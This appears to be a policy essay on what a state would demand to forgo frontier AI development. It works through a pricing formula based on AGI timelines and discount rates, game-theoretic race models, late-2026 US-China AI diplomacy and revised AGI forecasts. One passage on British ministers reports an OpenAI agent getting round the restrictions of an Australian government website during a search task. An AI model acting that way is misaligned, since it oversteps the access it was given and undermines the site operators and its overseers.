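# How AGI timeline beliefs and discount rates change the price of AI restraint

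## What does it mean for AI restraint to have a price?

The price of AI restraint is the least compensation a state would accept for holding back from developing the most advanced AI. A state that holds back gives up something it expects to be valuable, so it will probably want something in return. How much it wants depends on when it expects the most valuable systems to arrive, whether it could have built them in time, and how much it values gains years away compared with gains now.

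Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches capable humans at nearly all intellectual work, though forecasters use different thresholds. Restraint here means a state's commitment not to develop frontier AI, or to stop at an agreed level, either for a fixed time or permanently.

### An imagined bargain

Suppose a middle-sized country, the latecomer, has a national AI laboratory, some good engineers and one large data centre, and its best model trails the leading American and Chinese ones by several years. A coalition of richer states, the payer, fears that every additional frontier developer increases the danger of accidents and the pressure on everyone else to hurry. The payer offers the latecomer advanced chips for its hospitals and universities, cheap access to the coalition's best models, and a yearly sum of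 money. In return, the latecomer promises not to train any model above an agreed level of capability. It may still use AI, sell software built on it, and do research below that level.

The latecomer's finance minister then has to work out what the country would give up by making the promise. Most countries will buy AI services from abroad whatever happens, and this one could still do so under the agreement. It would lose the extra gains from having its own AGI, such as profits, military independence, and freedom from a foreign supplier who might one day cut it off. These extra gains are the prize. The loss also depends on whether the country would ever have won the prize. A state's catch-up time is the average number of years it would need to reach the frontier by its own efforts. A government that privately expects to need thirty years gives up much less than one that expects to need three.

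The minister's answer is what economists call a reservation price, the payment below which the country does better to refuse. The payer has a maximum it would give to have one fewer frontier developer, and a deal is possible only if that maximum exceeds the country's minimum. Neither side has much reason to reveal its figure, since the country gains by exaggerating its laboratory's promise and the payer by understating its worry.

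The price of AI restraint is no longer purely hypothetical for a handful of countries. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) described the United States and China as the main frontier states at the start of 2025, and noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also pursuing frontier capabilities.

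### Valuing a gain that lies years away

The payment may begin at once but the prize comes later, so the minister needs a discount rate to compare them. This is the yearly percentage by which a person or government marks down a later gain against the same gain today. People discount because money in hand can earn a return and because a promised gain may never come. A government may also expect its citizens to be richer later and so to need the gain less.

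Suppose a gain worth 100 arrives in ten years. With continuous compounding, which applies the discount at every instant instead of once a year, its value today is 100 × e^(−rate × years), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 3.5%, the exponent is −0.35 and the gain is worth about 70 today. At 10%, the exponent is −1 and it is worth about 37. A treasury that discounts at 10% would therefore give up the same gain for roughly half of what a treasury that discounts at 3.5% would ask.

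### A price that rests on beliefs

Governments have long paid people not to do things. When a government pays a farmer to leave a field fallow, both can look up the price of wheat and the field's past yields, and they know the month of the harvest. If they get the payment wrong, they can correct it next season.

AI restraint has none of these supports. The parties give up a share in an event that nobody can date, and they can only hold beliefs about whether and when it will happen. Such a belief is called a timeline, and it is usually a probability distribution. An official might think, for example, that AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving within three years, an even chance within ten, and some chance of never arriving. Simple calculations can replace the distribution with the number of years until the official expects AGI, but this hides how unsure the official is.

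Two states with identical laboratories and discount rates may honestly name very different prices because their advisers read the same evidence differently. A payer can send inspectors to count the chips in a data centre, but it cannot verify what a latecomer believes, and a latecomer that would profit from claiming a particular timeline may well claim it. The price can also change after both sides have signed. If a laboratory in another country releases a startling new model, ministers may revise their timelines within a week, and a payment that looked generous in spring may seem unfairly low by autumn, although nothing in the latecomer's own territory has changed.

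A change in beliefs about when AGI will arrive can push the price of restraint in both directions. If AGI is coming soon, discounting reduces the value of the prize only slightly, which raises the price. But a latecomer also has less time to catch up and is more likely to miss the prize with or without a deal, which lowers the price. The net effect depends on the catch-up time and the discount rate, and a short formula can combine these with the timeline.

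### What a payer could offer

Most thinking about compensation has been about benefit sharing, which Dennis and colleagues define as efforts to widen and speed up international access to AI's economic and societal benefits. Some advocates want to help poorer countries grow, and others want those countries to have technology of their own. The motive most relevant to restraint is strategic, where a leading state shares benefits because it wants something in return. Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits into development resources, access to finished systems, and money. They did not intend these as payments for restraint, and the three are not equally suited to that use.

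Development resources include computing power, data, training for engineers and information about how developers train their models. In a summary of the report under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest that governments could pool computing power much as European states pool the cost of particle physics at CERN. These resources are awkward as payment for restraint because a state needs them to build frontier AI. A latecomer that accepts them and later breaks or leaves the agreement will have used the payer's help to catch up faster. A careful payer would therefore offer chips on terms that let the recipient run existing models but not train large new ones, and such chips are worth less to the recipient.

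Access to finished systems is easier to arrange. Clare and colleagues mention lower prices for poorer regions and export finance from frontier states, and they judge access sharing relatively tractable if someone guards against misuse. They also raise two difficulties that reduce its value as compensation. First, much access may spread without any deal, since developers have been cutting prices quickly and users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, which anyone can run. A state will not count access it could have bought anyway as compensation. Second, the recipient may become dependent on a provider that runs the systems on its own servers and can withdraw access at any time, which should worry the recipient even though it reassures the provider.

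Money is the most flexible of the three for whoever receives it. Companies might give away profits above some threshold, or a global fund might buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Clare and colleagues expect serious difficulty putting any of this into practice, and note that cash may do little for a state that mainly wants a say in how AI develops. If a government sees independence as most of the prize, its reservation price may be very high, or no sum may be enough.

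Several proposals use benefits as an inducement. Dennis and colleagues suggest that giving benefits only to states that comply with safety rules could draw states into international agreements. *Chips for Peace*, by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, sketches a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI safety at home, stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and share benefits to offset the burden of the rules. Obeying safety rules is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up frontier development. For states asked to give it up, writers on AI diplomacy distinguish benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly where it was, from power sharing, which shifts it. Power sharing might give these states votes on how the leading state develops its most advanced systems, or unmonitored use of them. A small latecomer might settle for money and a security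 guarantee. It is hard to imagine China doing so, since it would have to trust the United States to keep its promises once the United States was much stronger.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss the dangers of AI, but as far as the public record shows, they have not discussed paying anyone to hold back. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue".

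Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American public broadcaster, that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were grave enough to pass on. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that the channel was still not working by mid-November and that the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

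Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and as warning that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. The rest of the speech was largely about trade, where the terms were much more definite. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the Treasury's released text, reports a consensus to find better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. Tariff negotiators can compare concessions in dollars, but the accounts of the AI dialogue give no figures for anything in it.

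Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The main result on AI came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi makes a broader and vaguer call for more communication on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump told reporters that he favoured safeguards at least on a minimal basis, but when asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according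 to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. At most, the leaders agreed on how armed forces may use AI, without limiting how capable either country may make it.

Anyone paying China for restraint would probably offer chips, but American policy was moving towards denying them. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Denial differs from restraint because the denied state has agreed to nothing and gets nothing in return, though denial may lower the price of a later deal by lengthening the time that state needs to catch up. AsiaOne reports that Bessent, defending the administration's chip policy, told CNBC that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may buy under licence, because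 it was trying to build its own supply. If he is right, chips would be a weaker inducement for China than their scarcity suggests.

Analysts expected little more. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the United States was ahead, VOA reported, but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. That belief keeps the minimum price China would accept for restraint high. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

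No state is publicly known to have accepted payment for AI restraint. Negotiators therefore have no past sale to base a price on, and anyone who wants a figure has to estimate it from what a state believes about AGI and how it values the future.

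## How do the arrival date and the discount rate set the price?

The latecomer's finance minister can put the whole calculation on one line:

P = V × (1 − e^(−T/k)) × e^(−rT)

P is the reservation price, V the prize, T the number of years until AGI arrives, k the catch-up time in years, and r the discount rate. The formula is for illustration, and its results are not estimates. Nobody has measured the prize for any country, so the examples set V at 100, which makes each price a percentage of the prize.

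### Building the price

The middle term, 1 − e^(−T/k), is the chance that the state reaches the frontier before AGI arrives. The formula is based on the assumption that a state trying to catch up has the same chance of succeeding in every year, with an average wait of k years. If the average wait is ten years, the state has a 26% chance of succeeding within three years, 63% within ten and 95% within thirty. This assumption overstates the chances of a country that starts far behind, since a laboratory ten years behind has almost no chance of catching up in its first year.

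A follower can also take much longer to catch up than the lag that analysts quote. In a scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower that trails by six months needs twelve to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it learns less from the leader's work as the gap closes.

The last term, e^(−rT), is the ordinary discount factor. If a latecomer has a catch-up time of ten years, expects AGI in ten years and discounts at 3.5%, its chance of being in time is 0.632 and its discount factor is 0.705. Multiplying the two together and then by 100 gives a price of 44.5.

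An earlier arrival date raises the last term and lowers the middle one. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how far behind the state is. The table compares the latecomer with a state near the frontier, whose catch-up time is one year.

| State | Discount rate | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the frontier (k = 1) | 3.5% | 85.5 | 70.5 | 35.0 |
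| Near the frontier (k = 1) | 10% | 70.4 | 36.8 | 5.0 |
| Latecomer (k = 10) | 3.5% | 23.3 | 44.5 | 33.3 |
| Latecomer (k = 10) | 10% | 19.2 | 23.3 | 4.7 |

With short timelines, the near-frontier state asks a high price for restraint and the latecomer asks a low one. If both states discount at 3.5% and AGI is three years away, the near-frontier state asks almost four times as much as the latecomer. If AGI is thirty years away, the two prices are nearly equal, at 35.0 and 33.3, because even the latecomer will probably have caught up by then.

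The discount rate matters more the further off AGI is. Raising it from 3.5% to 10% lowers the near-frontier state's price by less than a fifth when AGI is three years away, but cuts it to a seventh when AGI is thirty years away. Two governments that expect AGI very soon can therefore use different discount rates and still arrive at similar prices.

The latecomer would probably have missed the frontier anyway, so its price is low, but its promise also removes little danger. A payer that expects AGI in three years could restrain three such latecomers for less than it would cost to restrain one near-frontier state, but that might still be a poor use of its money.

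### Where the price peaks

The latecomer's price rises and then falls as the arrival date moves further away, so some date makes it highest. Multiplying out the brackets gives

P / V = e^(−rT) − e^(−(r + 1/k)T).

The price stops rising where the slope of this expression with respect to T is zero, which happens when

(r + 1/k) × e^(−(r + 1/k)T) = r × e^(−rT).

Dividing both sides by r and by e^(−(r + 1/k)T) leaves e^(T/k) = 1 + 1/(rk), and taking logarithms gives the date of the peak:

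T* = k × ln(1 + 1/(rk)).

With a discount rate of 3.5%, the latecomer's asking price peaks at about 46, at 13.5 years. Raising the rate to 10% lowers the peak to about 25 and moves it to 6.9 years.

When AGI is three years away, one more year would raise the latecomer's chance of being in time at a rate of about 29% a year, while discounting takes off only 3.5%. The two rates are equal at 13.5 years, which is why the peak is there. At thirty years, an extra year adds only about 0.5% to the chance, so discounting outweighs the gain.

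News that AGI will arrive sooner can therefore raise or lower a latecomer's price. At a 3.5% discount rate, the price rises from 42.9 to 46.0 when its advisers' forecast shortens from twenty years to fifteen, then falls to 33.0 when the forecast shortens to five. The same news can also move the prices of two latecomers with identical laboratories in opposite directions. If both shorten their forecasts from fifteen years to ten, the one that discounts at 3.5% lowers its price slightly, from 46.0 to 44.5, while the one that discounts at 10% raises its price from 17.3 to 23.3. An outside payer might suspect one of them of bargaining tricks.

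The near-frontier state's price also peaks, when AGI is 3.4 years away at the lower discount rate and 2.4 years away at the higher one. At 3.5%, the state's price would be 61 if AGI were a year away and 39 if it were six months away. When AGI is very close, even a strong competitor may run out of time unless it has already reached the frontier.

### What the formula leaves out

A state that restrains itself saves the cost of its programme, which lowers the price of its restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary GovAI paper on dangerous technology races, lists this saving among a latecomer's reasons to accept a deal. If the prize is 100, a latecomer might otherwise spend 2 a year until AGI arrives. At a discount rate of 3.5%, ten years of that spending is worth about 17 today, so the price falls from 44.5 to about 28. Thirty years of spending is worth about 37,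 more than the 33.3 the latecomer could hope to gain, so it would do better to stop even without payment. The calculation ignores prestige and spin-offs, for which governments sometimes keep such programmes going.

Restraint may also reduce the danger to the state, by an amount that depends on how much its own programme adds to the world's risk. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research creates a risk of disaster that everyone shares. If a latecomer believes its programme adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of ten times the prize, restraint spares it an expected loss of 10% of the prize, or about 7% after ten years of discounting at 3.5%.

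Many officials would reply that other countries will race anyway, so most of the danger will come whatever their own country does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) answers that a country that races changes its opponent's perceived incentives. That answer is stronger for a state near the frontier than for a distant latecomer, whose laboratory hardly anyone is watching.

Greater danger can raise the price of restraint. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states deciding when to deploy AGI. In the model, a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an additional reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium grows with the size of the feared disaster, so such a state would want more in return for stepping aside when it fears a worse outcome.

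The formula also treats the arrival date as a single number, but a real minister has a range of possible dates in mind. The right price is the average of the prices at each date, which can differ a good deal from the price at the average date. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in thirty, an average of 16.5. At a 3.5% discount rate, the latecomer's price at 16.5 years is about 45, but the average of its prices at three and thirty years is only 28. Its price is lower at both dates because three years leaves it too little time and a prize thirty years away is heavily discounted. Under the same averaging, the near-frontier state's price rises slightly, from 56 to 60.

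Stafford and Trager assume that each new discovery has the same chance of being the decisive one. If AGI also has the same chance of arriving each year, with an average wait of ten years, the latecomer's price falls from 44.5 to about 32 and the near-frontier state's from 70.5 to about 65, because AGI might then arrive within months. Uncertainty lowers the latecomer's price in both examples, but its effect on the near-frontier state's price depends on the shape of the forecast. Any chance that AGI never arrives lowers every price in proportion.

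The last omission, probably the largest, is that the formula holds the prize at 100 no matter who else has AGI, though having AGI alone differs from being the tenth country to have it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the winner of a safe race 1 and the loser 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is small, the prize is small and so is the price of restraint. If W is near 1, a state is being asked to accept almost total loss. Stafford and Trager also include a continuing loss for the loser, for example from living under a dominant rival, and avoiding that loss becomes part of the prize.

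Each state that agrees to hold back leaves fewer rivals for those still racing, which may raise the value of winning and therefore the price of the next state's promise. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that decisive races, in which a small lead makes victory much more likely, are usually more dangerous. A payer would therefore face the highest prices in the races it most wants to slow.

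### Short races and long ones

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of AI races in which timing matters, though none of the three discussed here was designed to price restraint. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask in *To regulate or not* how the length of a race changes competitors' willingness to take precautions.

The race has W rounds of development. In each round the competitors share a modest income, b, from the products they have so far, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize, B. A competitor can follow safety procedures, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and move s times as fast, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. A simulation of 100 players, who tend to copy whoever is doing best, then shows which behaviour spreads.

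A race counts as short when the prize divided by the number of rounds, B/W, is much larger than the income per round. In the paper's example, the prize is 10,000 and the income is 4 per round. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the income, but over a million rounds it is worth only 0.01 per round, so the players might as well ignore it.

In a short race, two careful rivals split the prize and each get B/2W per round. Two reckless rivals finish s times sooner, so each gets sB/2W per round, but only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster. Caution is better for both when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. For caution to spread, it must also hold up against a reckless rival that takes the whole prize, which requires p to be greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If recklessness makes a competitor one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the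 risk is between these thresholds, everyone would be better off careful, but the players tend to become reckless. This range widens as more competitors join, since any one of them may be reckless and win.

In a long race the steady income matters more than the prize, and careful players mostly prevail without anyone forcing them to be careful. Where private and common interests still conflict, the risk of disaster is low and the players are instead more careful than is good for them as a group, so the authors suggest encouraging them to take more risks.

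Both this model and the pricing formula make a distant AGI a weaker reason to race, but in different ways. Han and colleagues use no discount rate. They average the prize over the number of rounds, so doubling the length of the race halves the prize per round. All their players also start level, so a short race never leaves anyone without time to catch up, and their results include no equivalent of the latecomer whose restraint has a low price.

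Their model shows that income earned before the finish matters, which the formula ignores. If an agreement cost a country 2 a year in income for thirty years, the loss would be worth about 37 today at a 3.5% discount rate. That is more than the discounted prize of any state in the table that expects AGI in thirty years. Under long timelines, the price of restraint may therefore depend mostly on what a state is still allowed to sell, and a payer could lower it by setting the limit high enough to allow ordinary products.

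Stafford and Trager object that Han and colleagues do not model strategic choice, because their players copy successful strategies instead of reasoning about what rivals will do next. The objection is reasonable, since in real diplomacy a few governments watch each other closely. But the length of the race matters because of how B/W compares with b, and it would probably still matter if the players made decisions differently.

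### When leaders share discoveries

Stafford and Trager's model has two states, a leader and a laggard, each adding to a stock of AI knowledge. Research costs money in every period and succeeds only some of the time. Eventually a discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, their term for a breakthrough that changes the strategic position, but nobody knows in advance which one. In every later period, the winner gains and the loser is harmed. Any research can also cause an accident that harms both.

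The states can avoid the race through a pact. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. In return, the laggard does no research. If either cheats, both return to racing permanently.

Whether a pact is possible depends on the size of the gap. When everyday advances in AI bring little benefit, a laggard far enough behind will stop racing with or without a deal. The authors call this the Hopeless Laggard effect, and it fits the latecomer's low price in the table. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise note that a state that learns it is far behind may choose to give up the prize.

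When everyday advances bring larger benefits, even a laggard with no hope of winning wants to keep researching, and the leader must decide whether to share its discoveries in return for the laggard's cooperation. In one example, a pact holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to keep racing. With a gap of three or more, the leader is safe enough not to share. The authors call this the Goldilocks effect. When they cut the loser's cost in the same example from 4 per period to 1, no pact holds at any gap, because the leader no longer fears losing enough to share.

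This adds the payer's side of the bargain, which the formula leaves out. A latecomer with a reservation price of 23.3 will be paid that much only if somebody thinks its programme is a threat. Under short timelines, the countries willing to accept the least may also receive no offers.

Stafford and Trager also compare sharing knowledge with paying cash. When the leader pays cash, the gap between the two states widens every year, until the laggard can no longer race effectively and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Stafford and Trager find that cash deals tend to collapse when discoveries come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is a long way off. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has to keep its side of the deal.

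This complicates the case against paying in development resources. They are risky for the payer because they help the recipient develop AI, but that help also lets the recipient punish a payer that stops delivering. If the payer offers only money or access, the recipient may ask for more, or for most of it in advance.

The paper's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to other states. Several countries able to build a bomb within about a decade objected to giving up that option for nothing in return. Before the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, the superpowers added articles guaranteeing access to peaceful nuclear technology.

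The historian Dane Swango disputes that the United States meant this as a trade. Other researchers have found that states which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. The case still suggests that countries close to a dangerous technology can insist on something in return. It offers less guidance about timelines, because the bomb already existed.

### Sharing the prize

Tan's model concerns the last stage of a race, when either of two states could deploy AGI. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the first state to deploy gets a share 1 − S of its value while the other gets S. With probability 1 − π it causes a disaster in which each state loses D. The first state's expected payoff is (1 − S) × π × value − (1 − π) × D − I, and the other's is S × π × value − (1 − π) × D.

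A state prefers to go first when the first payoff is larger than the second. The disaster term appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. The state deploys as soon as the value of AGI exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is one half, and a disaster costs each state 100. If the winner takes everything, a state will deploy once AGI is worth 20. But deploying would break even on average for that state only if AGI were worth 120, and for the two states together only if it were worth 220. Tan calls the range in which rivalry forces states to deploy at an expected loss the suicide region, and shows that it widens as the disaster gets worse.

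Giving the loser a share of the gains raises the threshold value of AGI above which a state hurries. The threshold is 40 if the loser gets 25% and 100 if it gets 40%. With equal shares, no value of AGI is high enough to make a state hurry, because it would get just as much by letting the other go first. In this example, the loser needs about 45% to raise the threshold to 220, the value at which deployment is worthwhile for both states together. The required share rises towards 50% as the possible disaster grows.

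The price of restraint depends on 1 − 2S, the winner's advantage over the loser. If a state expects a quarter of the gains without developing AGI itself, its prize falls from 100 to 50 and every price in the table halves. With equal shares, its price is zero. The promised share is itself a form of payment, but the payer owes it only if AGI arrives and works, which suits two governments that disagree about when AGI will arrive. However, the winner must hand over a large part of its gains when nobody can easily force it to.

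If the states shared the benefits equally, the second state would get them without paying for deployment. Each would therefore rather wait for the other to deploy, and a safe and useful system might sit unused.

Tan notes that the result holds however patient the states are, since they compare two payoffs at a single moment. Similarly, the discount rate has less effect on the price in the pricing formula as AGI gets close, because the discount factor approaches 1. A government's discount rate therefore matters a great deal when it negotiates a decade before AGI, but hardly at all in the final months.

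The model assumes that the race is already under way and that each state treats its rival's haste as fixed. Tan contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who let two states choose whether to cooperate before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The disagreement is about whether one state's restraint can still change what the other does. If it can, a state will accept a lower price because holding back also reduces the danger it faces. If it cannot, the state faces the same danger either way, so the payer has to cover the full value of the prize.

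## When do governments expect AGI, and how far do they differ?

To apply the pricing formula to a real country, a payer would have to know when its government expects AGI. Officials often talk about advanced AI but rarely say when they expect it, and the few who name a year tend not to define what will have happened by then. Governments mostly publish targets, and a government can pursue the same target whether it expects AGI in three years or in thirty.

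### What officials have said

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Technology executives signed a separate accord under the new name the same day (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). AI researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that surpass people at virtually every intellectual task, a higher bar than AGI, so a foreign ministry might read the order as an announcement that AGI has already arrived.

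The legal definition does not support that reading. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) reports that the new term for now covers the same systems as the existing statutory definition of AI, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. Trump's science adviser had sixty days to propose a new definition. IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) puts the deadline in late November and notes that Congress need not adopt the proposal.

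Trump's stated reason for the name change, that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, has little to do with forecasting. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes him saying this to the United Nations, and also quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls the new name "just marketing". The administration's main strategy document, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, commits the United States to winning a race for global dominance in AI and gives no year for AGI. Treasury Secretary Bessent expects the talks with China to cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. An official could worry about either danger without expecting AGI.

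British ministers have adopted similar language. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a press conference that the country was crossing the threshold into the age of superintelligence, according to LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*. As evidence, he cited an incident in Australia in which an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got round the restrictions on a government website. He thought Britain's cyber defences would probably be breached too. His remarks don't show when he expects AGI, since they would fit a forecast of either 2027 or 2045.

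The clearest date from a senior official came from European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. In a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, she said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that they now expected this in 2026. She used the example to argue for a more flexible budget. Dozens of scientists later called on her to withdraw the claim, saying it relied on the promises of AI company executives. If they were right, the most definite European date came from company forecasts. The year 2026 is almost over, but nobody can judge her prediction because there is no agreed test for "approach" or "human reasoning".

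China's government publishes more dates than any of these, and they are all targets. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration in key sectors by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. These targets concern how widely people use AI, and they would make sense whether a planner expected AI to remain a useful tool for decades or expected AGI in 2029 and wanted factories and hospitals ready for it.

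Scholars disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. Those who think it is can point to a Politburo meeting in April 2023 that called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University have also traced Chinese work on routes to AGI other than large language models. Sceptics answer that the phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that the plans that include numbers are about AI adoption.

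One outside test gives the sceptics some support. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, imagined that China's leaders would "wake up" to AGI by the middle of 2026, merge the country's main AI projects and make computing power a top priority. In August 2026 the group judged that this had apparently not happened, though its members admitted that they were not experts on China and supposed that some awakening had taken place there, as it had everywhere. Since then, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun has welcomed the dialogue with Washington and asked for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, but he gave no dates.

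Middle powers tend to state their AI ambitions as a rank. South Korea's government, for example, wants the country to be among the top three AI powers. A target rank is even less informative than a target year about when a government expects AGI, because a country could be in the top three whenever AGI arrives.

### The range governments have accepted together

Governments have also taken part in two joint assessments. An international team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from a panel nominated by more than thirty governments and international bodies. The team thought progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI began to accelerate AI research. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies,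 published four scenarios for the same period, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

Neither document gives a date for AGI. The advisers on Bengio's panel did not control its wording, so although governments helped to produce even this range, they have not promised to plan by it. The range is also so wide that a finance minister who wanted to demand a lot in return for restraint and one who thought the subject overblown could quote the same paragraph.

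### The forecasts officials can draw on

A government that wants a date for AGI has to rely on outside forecasts. There are many, but forecasters define AGI in different ways, and some have changed their estimates several times since the start of 2025.

The AI Futures Project uses AGI to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it calls top-expert-dominating AI. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives each forecaster's median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, was 2070 in 2018, 2030 by the end of 2020, and 2027 in January 2025. Over the following year it moved later, to 2028, then to the end of 2029, and by January 2026 to December 2030. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from 2031 in April 2025 to the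 start of 2035 in January 2026.

Kokotajlo attributed his first revision mainly to an argument, developed by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing the real job. Lifland lengthened his timelines partly because of corrections to the group's own model and partly because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. For several months, some of the best-known advocates of short timelines were therefore telling officials that they had more time than previously forecast. Newspapers reported this as a retreat, and the forecasters complained that reporters had compared the most likely year in their old forecast with the median in their new one.

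The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which had been getting later, about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033 respectively. The change came partly from new measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo had thought that an AI able to replace a company's programmers would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but the quality of one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, persuaded him to lower the requirement to one year. In August the dates moved slightly earlier again. The group also announced that its future forecasts would assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow them. Its members had not been consistent about this before, so their earlier and later medians are not strictly comparable.

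This assumption is convenient for estimating the price of restraint. The latecomer's finance minister needs to know what the country would give up by signing, which depends on when AGI would arrive if nobody held back.

The largest revision came in November. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, had sent four researchers to spend eleven weeks inside Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating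 AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster.

Their reasoning starts from METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which they convert into progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November 2026. The group kept only the model runs that matched this figure, and in half of those the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. A straight-line extension of the recent rate of improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

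The weakest part of the case is METR's evidence, which outsiders mostly cannot see. Anthropic redacted the most important parts, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said they were proprietary and could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Critics have also questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and 1.3 would have been much less of a shock. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted any would overturn the main conclusion.

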